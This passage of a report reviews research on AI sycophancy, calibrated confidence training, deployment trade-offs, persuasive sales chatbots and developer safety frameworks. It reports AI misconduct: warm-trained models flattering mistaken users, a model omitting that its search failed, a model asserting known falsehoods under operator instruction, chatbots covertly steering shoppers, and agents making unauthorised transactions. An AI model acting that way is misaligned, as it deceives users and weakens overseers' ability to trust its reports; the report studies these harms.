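Changing a model's tone can also change how often it is right. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, ranging from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, to be warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations with more empathy and validation but the same factual content, then trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies. (The section on stakes cited an earlier version of this study.)

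The original and warm models answered questions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, medicine and conspiracy theories. The warm models made more errors on all four subjects, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, in medicine. The gap between the two versions depended on what else the user wrote:

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question and admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
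| Question and a false belief | 11.0 points |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question, a false belief and emotion | 12.1 points |

The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average for plain questions. That average is still a large change, given that the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. An evaluator who tests only plain questions would miss the larger losses in accuracy with sad or mistaken users, who may most need an accurate answer.

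Ibrahim and colleagues tested other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but their error rates were still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. Most did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't simply damaged them. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals', so further training alone doesn't explain the warm models' added errors.

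Telling a model in its instructions to be warm had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. This matters to companies that customise a model they didn't train, because a few sentences asking for warmth could lower its accuracy after the developer has finished testing.

The study doesn't show that warmth necessarily reduces accuracy. Its training examples rewarded a warm style but didn't specifically teach models to disagree kindly, as a good therapist does. The study also didn't measure how much people believed the warm answers. The Penn State finding that people trust conversational chatbots more suggests that warmth could widen the gap by both lowering accuracy and raising trust, but confirming this would require an experiment that measures accuracy and belief on the same answers.

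### Making honest confidence pay

The most direct repair is to include stated confidence in the reward. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, published in April, have the model answer a question and then state its confidence *p*. It earns 2*p* − *p*² if the answer is right and −*p*² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is

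*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*² = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)²

The squared difference is zero when *p* = *q* and reduces the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.36 points on average, while stating 90% earns 0.27. The other term, *q*², grows with accuracy, so the model still gains from getting more answers right. The reward is equivalent to giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty.

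A scoring rule is called proper if a model gets its highest expected score by reporting its true confidence. A simpler rule, which isn't proper, might add *p* points for a right answer and subtract *p* points for a wrong one, where *p* is the model's stated confidence. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its expected reward is *p*(2*q* − 1), which is highest at *p* = 100% whenever the model is more likely right than wrong. Training with this rule would teach the model to state complete confidence in answers it had a 51% chance of getting right.

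Guo and colleagues used a proper scoring rule to train a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. On short factual questions, its expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. Average confidence dropped from 87% to 40%, and the share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%.

On questions where the model stated at least 70% confidence, it was right in 24% of repeated attempts before the training and 78% afterwards, so it hadn't just learned to state lower numbers. This is consistent with the earlier work on activations, which suggests that a model already has some information about its accuracy that it doesn't express.

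Across 2,500 questions from different sources, training reduced calibration error from 41 points to 12, but only from 24 to 21 on questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. On those questions, the model went from overconfident to underconfident. After training, it got 68% of the answers right, but its average confidence was only about 48%.

The trained model's confidence was still useful for deciding when to look up evidence. Guo and colleagues let the model look up evidence when its confidence was low. It did so for 48% of questions and got 42% of all questions right. Without the confidence training, the model followed the same instructions but looked up evidence for only 13% of questions and got 22% right. When it always looked up evidence, it got 28% right.

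Other repairs start with models already trained on human preferences. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) applied calibration-aware training to four such open models with seven or eight billion parameters. In its calibration curves, this training gave a lower calibration error than temperature scaling or leaving the model unchanged.

### Does honesty cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues warn that rewarding an overconfident model for both accuracy and calibration creates a conflict. If the model's confidence tends to rise with its accuracy, the accuracy reward will push its confidence up while the calibration reward pushes it down. On AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, training with a proper scoring rule cut overconfidence from 51 to 21 points, but accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%.

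Their method separates the two rewards. The model writes its solution first and its confidence last. The correctness reward applies only to the solution, and the calibration reward only to the confidence figure. The confidence target combines whether that particular answer was right with how often the model solved the same problem over several attempts. On the five tests, the method reached 61% accuracy with a calibration error of 13 points.

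The combined reward may reduce accuracy less than the AIME result suggests. AIME has only 30 problems, and over all five tests the combined reward lowered accuracy by less than a point (56.5% against 57.4%). In a later study, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues used the same base model and more tests and found no loss. They measured 65% accuracy in mathematics with the combined reward and 64% with a right-or-wrong reward.

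### Why the starting point matters

Wang and colleagues identified a different obstacle. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, and the three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Training therefore gives such models few chances to learn when a low figure, such as 30%, is correct.

More exactly, each update changes the model's tendency to state a particular figure in proportion to

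π × (*u* − *J*)

where π is how often the model already states it, *u* is the average reward for stating it, and *J* is the average reward over all the figures it states. If π is 0.001, the push is tiny even when the figure would earn a much higher reward. The reward can then lower average confidence by shifting the model among a few favourite figures, without teaching it to separate right answers from wrong ones. After such training, a Qwen model's accuracy was 39% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its confidence was only 10% lower.

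Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. Each response gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and that response's score, which is 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, its correct responses get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. The average target is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, which equals the model's success rate.

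The researchers then select the same number of responses for each target, so the model trains on the whole range. It learns confidence from all these responses but imitates the reasoning only in the correct ones, because copying failed solutions would make it worse at the task.

### Do the repairs hold outside the training questions?

All the reinforcement learning in Wang and colleagues' study used mathematics problems. They tested Qwen3-8B on eight sets of mathematics questions and eight sets of general questions, mostly about facts or written passages. The confidence is what the model stated:

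| | Mathematics: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | General: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59% | 34 points | 0.72 | 45% | 47 points | 0.66 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 64% | 32 points | 0.73 | 44% | 52 points | 0.64 |
| Proper scoring rule | 65% | 14 points | 0.82 | 44% | 31 points | 0.69 |
| Proper scoring rule after the extra stage | 67% | 9 points | 0.86 | 46% | 18 points | 0.71 |

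Training a model on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward made it more accurate in that subject, which reduced its calibration error. On general questions, the model became slightly less accurate and its calibration error rose by about 5 points. Testing only mathematics would miss that its confidence had become less trustworthy on other subjects.

The improvements in mathematics carried over only partly to general questions. With the extra stage, calibration error there fell from 47 to 18 points, still twice the error in mathematics. Discrimination improved much less, from 0.66 to 0.71. Outside mathematics, the training mostly lowered the model's confidence to a more realistic level and did little to help users tell which answers to check.

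The same approach worked less well when the model expressed its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high". On general questions, the extra stage lowered the calibration error from 24 to 20 points. Good results with percentages won't necessarily carry over to words, so a developer who wants a model to use words will have to test them separately.

### Long answers and human listeners

The questions in these tests generally have one result to check. In a long answer, a single figure at the end doesn't show which claims to doubt. Guo and colleagues' second method partly addresses this by training the model to insert a marker wherever its reasoning seems unreliable. Their results imply that the marker appeared in about 82% of responses with wrong answers, but also in about 36% of those with right ones. This method, too, has been tried mainly on short factual questions.

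Rewarding a model for expressing honest confidence in every claim of a biography or legal memo would require judging whether each claim is true. If an automated fact-checker made those judgments, the model would also learn the checker's mistakes.

Persuasive conversation poses a different problem because the repairs barely change the part of the answer that persuades. Guo and colleagues compared their model's word choices before and after training and found that training mainly changed the confidence figure and left the reasoning largely unaffected. Ma and colleagues deliberately prevent the confidence reward from influencing the reasoning. This protects accuracy, but a reader who skips the number gets much the same argument as before. The rewriting system by Yeh and colleagues is more promising because it changes the wording, and it reduced miscalibration with each of the three confidence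 signals they tried. However, they tested it on questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA, so the results don't show what happens when a listener argues back.

None of these repair experiments measured whether listeners trusted the model too much. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which proposes a repair that leaves the model unchanged, warns that better calibration may increase people's trust in outputs that can still be wrong. That could easily happen if a product gained a reputation for honesty and its users stopped reading the confidence figures. In the reanalysis by Steyvers and colleagues, however, listeners were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's confidence.

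A developer could settle the question for a particular product by running the joint test on the checkpoints before and after the repair. All listeners would see the model's answer and explanation, but only half would see its confidence. If belief in wrong answers falls only among those who see the confidence, the product has to display it prominently for the repair to help.

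## Deciding whether and how to deploy

The same model can be safe in one product and harmful in another. The operator, the company that builds a product on a model, usually can't retrain the model but does control its instructions, its tools and what appears on the screen. To decide whether to launch, the operator has to know who will use the product, whether they can check an answer before acting on it, how much harm an uncaught error would do, and whether the operator itself gains from changing users' minds.

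### One model, two products

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and 8% wrongly, and declines the other 2%. People act on 70% of its answers, right or wrong. One company uses the model for a health information service and another for a coding assistant. Acting on a right answer is worth $5 in both, and acting on a wrong one costs $100 on average. (All these figures are invented, and the costs are equal only to isolate the effect of checking.)

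For every 1,000 health questions, people act on 630 right answers, worth $3,150, and 56 wrong ones, which cost $5,600, so the service causes a net loss of $2,450. Programmers also try 56 wrong answers, but their tests catch 90% of the errors. Each caught error wastes $2 of time, and each of the remaining five or six costs $100. These losses total about $660 against the same $3,150 in benefits, so the assistant produces a net gain of $2,490.

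The coding assistant breaks even if the tests catch about 45% of errors, and real tests may not catch many more. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment missed 48% of the trained model's wrong programs, a rate that would shrink the gain to about $410. An operator should measure how many errors its customers' tests catch before treating the code as checked.

If the answers were convincing enough that people acted on 90% of them instead of 70%, the coding assistant's gain would rise to $3,200 and the health service's loss would rise to $3,150.

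Caution has the opposite effect. The table applies the withholding rates from Zong and colleagues' test of GPT-5 mini:

| Value per 1,000 questions | Health service | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No extra caution | −$2,450 | $2,490 |
| I-CALM prompt (withholds 64% of wrong answers, 19% of right ones) | $540 | $2,310 |
| Plain instruction (withholds 88% of wrong answers, 53% of right ones) | $810 | $1,400 |

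The health service should launch only with one of the cautious prompts, while the coding assistant is better off without either. Those rates come from questions about obscure facts, so each operator would have to measure its own rates. The values in the table also assume that a withheld answer is worth nothing. A service that passes unanswered questions to a nurse recovers some of the lost value but has to pay the nurse.

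An operator also needs to know what people would do without the product. If they would otherwise use a search engine and end up $3,000 worse off per 1,000 questions, even the incautious health service would be an improvement. The evidence on how chatbots compare with the alternatives is mixed. They did worse than people's usual sources in Bean and colleagues' medical study, but about as well as search in Luettgau and colleagues' political study.

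An average cost of $100 can also come from many trivial errors and a rare disaster. A health service therefore needs a separate limit on missed emergencies, and should reject any version that exceeds it, even if its average cost is low.

### What the safeguards achieve and cost

Retrieval, which means having the model look up sources before it answers, gives listeners something to check, but it can fail without their noticing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Without that disclosure, someone using a health service would mistake an answer from memory for one based on sources. The operator can prevent this by having its own software display whether the search returned anything,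 rather than relying on the model to report it.

An instruction to use only accurate information is easy to add, and in Costello and colleagues' experiment it reduced a model's power to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds. It can't supply facts the model lacks, though, and operators can just as easily give the opposite instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows an operator's instructions to assert something it can identify as false, if it rates the harm as low. Anyone auditing a product should therefore read its instructions as well as test the underlying model.

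Showing the model's confidence could help a lot if people used it. In the health example, if they acted on 35% of wrong answers instead of 70%, and on as many right ones as before, the service would go from a loss of $2,450 to a gain of $350. But people may stop noticing hedges if they appear everywhere. In OpenAI's evaluations, Astra was less likely than earlier models to add excessive caveats. This may make the remaining caveats more noticeable, but it's an improvement only if the model keeps them on the answers that need them.

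Shorter and slower messages removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, but a short medical answer may omit something important. Tests scored with a checklist of desirable content encourage operators to favor longer answers, which have more chances to meet each criterion. OpenAI corrects for this in its health tests. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses, an answer loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowers GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8, with answers averaging 3,818 characters, and Astra's from 68.2 to 64.7, with answers averaging 3,185. An operator comparing two prompts could use the same correction so that length alone doesn't decide the result.

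For agents, asking a person first can prevent many errors. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a policy on when to stop and get the user's approval:

| Share of tasks with an unwanted outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
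| GPT-6 Astra, all kinds | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy helped the more careless model most. It did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause problems, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower.

Fluent writing can mislead human reviewers too. A reviewer with only the draft and a few minutes to read it will probably do little better than the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' passage test. Reviewers need the sources and enough time to read them. This makes review slow, which is a good reason to reserve it for answers with low confidence or high stakes.

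After release, operators can learn from the errors that users report. OpenAI reruns conversations in which users flagged a factual mistake and checks whether a new model repeats the mistake or makes others. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. But users flag only the mistakes they notice, so these conversations probably include too few convincing mistakes. An operator should also have experts check a random sample of answers that nobody complained about. If 8% of 500 sampled answers contain errors, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points.

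Automated monitoring can cover every conversation, but it requires extra computation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models increases computation by roughly 20%. That system looks for dangerous behaviour rather than false answers, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much computation continuous fact-checking would need.

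### Products built to persuade

The operator of a health service and its users both want accurate answers. A shop, a campaign or a charity may gain from an answer that is bad for the user. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far a chatbot can steer shoppers. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so a sponsored book was no more likely than any other to suit the reader.

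Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that really were, and it is zero for anyone who noticed no promotion:

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
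| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a very large effect, while chatting alone had little. The five models did not differ detectably. The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its intent, but it still sold nearly twice as many sponsored books as the search page, and few people could tell which books it was promoting.

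Labels are the usual remedy for advertising, but here they lowered sales of sponsored books by only 5.7 points. The margin of error is about 7 points, so the labels may have had no effect or may have reduced sales by as much as 12 points. The researchers also ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, so they were comparing people recruited weeks apart. Still, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book despite a warning and a label, so an operator can't assume that disclosure solves the problem.

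The chatbots rarely fabricated claims. Fabrications were only 3 points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books, though embellishment was 43 points more common. The best predictor of a sale was how the chatbots treated the other books. They added caveats and warnings to those books far more often than to sponsored ones (a difference of 55 points), and often described them flatly. Salvi and colleagues did not assign these techniques at random, so the link with sales may not be causal.

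If it is, an instruction to be accurate would leave much of the sales technique intact, because a caveat about a rival book can be true. It also means that a hedge can persuade. In these conversations, the model expressed doubt based on who was paying, not on how likely a book was to suit the reader. An operator or auditor can check for this by running the same requests with the sponsorships switched. If the caveats move to different books, they are not honest.

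Participants could swap their book for $1, which gives some indication of whether persuasion left them worse off. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion had genuinely convinced people. That conclusion may be too generous, since only 30% to 39% of each group preferred the book to a dollar. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the persuasion groups and 1 point in the search group. The 5-point drop means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book changed their minds. A shop could run the same test by telling a sample of customers what the chatbot's instructions were and offering a refund.

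The study covered a single shopping session for a cheap product, and participants did not spend their own money. People may resist more when they are buying a pension. But a real advertiser would match products to customers instead of sponsoring them at random, and might sell even more. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from sales targets and having outsiders audit the chatbot's instructions. Both proposals are sensible, but the study did not test them.

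Fundraisers and campaigns have a harder time getting people to talk at all. In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, Claude raised about 21p more per person than a neutral chat did. If a charity's text messages got the 1.7% reply rate that one American campaign reported, 100,000 messages would lead to 1,700 conversations and raise about £360 extra. Real donors might give far more than a share of a £1 bonus, or nothing, so a charity should run a small pilot before relying on the experimental figure. It should also count cancelled donations and complaints, because a donor who feels misled may not give again.

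OpenAI also restricts the use of its tools for campaigning and lobbying, and Anthropic added tests of longer conversations about elections when it evaluated Claude Opus 5. A campaign that can't use these models can use an open one instead, so such rules hinder automated persuasion more than they prevent it.

### What developers and regulators require

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a possible reason not to release a model. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, had a "critical" level for persuasion. A model would reach that level if it produced content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now deals with persuasion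 through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin attributes this to Astra's hacking ability and to the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so persuasion doesn't seem to be a reason for the change. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework's second version.

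Regulation has led OpenAI to address the subject again in a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to meet a Californian law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories assess their most capable models for systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The framework defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through election interference. It sets three tiers of risk each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

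Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets a critical level for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and so cause severe harm. A model that reaches this level needs a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before an internal body can approve its release.

This requirement can block deployment, but it is loose. The level is exploratory and isn't defined by a number. Reviewers may also consider whether competitors already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, so a very persuasive model could pass because another company released a similar one first.

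Google DeepMind (2026) has developed a way to measure manipulation with human participants. Its researchers recorded people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to a condition without AI or to one of two AI conditions with different degrees of steering, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour. They studied how well the AI manipulates people and how often it tries to. An operator that doesn't want to manipulate anyone should care most about how often the AI tries.

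Anthropic tests whether its models can run an influence campaign by themselves. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and the targets were simulated. That is a fair reading, and it shows the drawback of relying on simulated listeners, since the developer couldn't tell what an alarming score meant.

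The same document also reports factual accuracy, but from a separate test, and its table of contents has no section on calibration. In its hallucination results for Astra, OpenAI counts errors regardless of how sure the answers sounded. A buyer can learn from these documents that a model makes mistakes and may be persuasive, but not how often people believe the mistakes.

The three companies' policies deal with severe harm. None sets a limit on confident errors in everyday advice, so it is up to the operator to set one.

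### Should persuasiveness delay a release?

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework on the grounds that the risks don't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Several results described earlier support a relaxed view of these risks. Eight weeks of covert persuasion barely moved people's politics, most of the change in views among Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners had faded months later, and few voters answer a campaign's chatbot. Delaying a model also keeps its correct answers from people who would benefit from them.

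Critics reply that a problem can need a response from society and still be the developer's responsibility. The commentator thezvi makes this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds OpenAI's reasoning unpersuasive.

The critics' case is stronger when a service has many users. Suppose 100 million people each ask the health service in the example one question a month. If they act on 56 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, that is 5.6 million wrong answers a month. If one in 100,000 of those proves fatal, 56 people die every month. OpenAI counts a risk of more than 50 deaths as severe if they arise from a single incident, but these would occur in 56 separate incidents, and each might look like bad luck. Monitoring might also miss them, because people who believed the answers would have no reason to report them.

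A high persuasion score alone is a poor reason to block a release, because the same ability makes a reliable product more useful. A better reason would be a joint test showing that the model leaves people further from the truth on the questions it is meant to answer, or that it readily hides a sales motive when told to. All five models in the bookshop study would have met the second criterion. A developer could respond by restricting those uses instead of withholding the model.

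How far a developer can rely on monitoring also depends on how it releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can watch for misuse, change the safeguards and cut off an abusive customer. It can do none of these things once it publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, so it has to test an open model before release.
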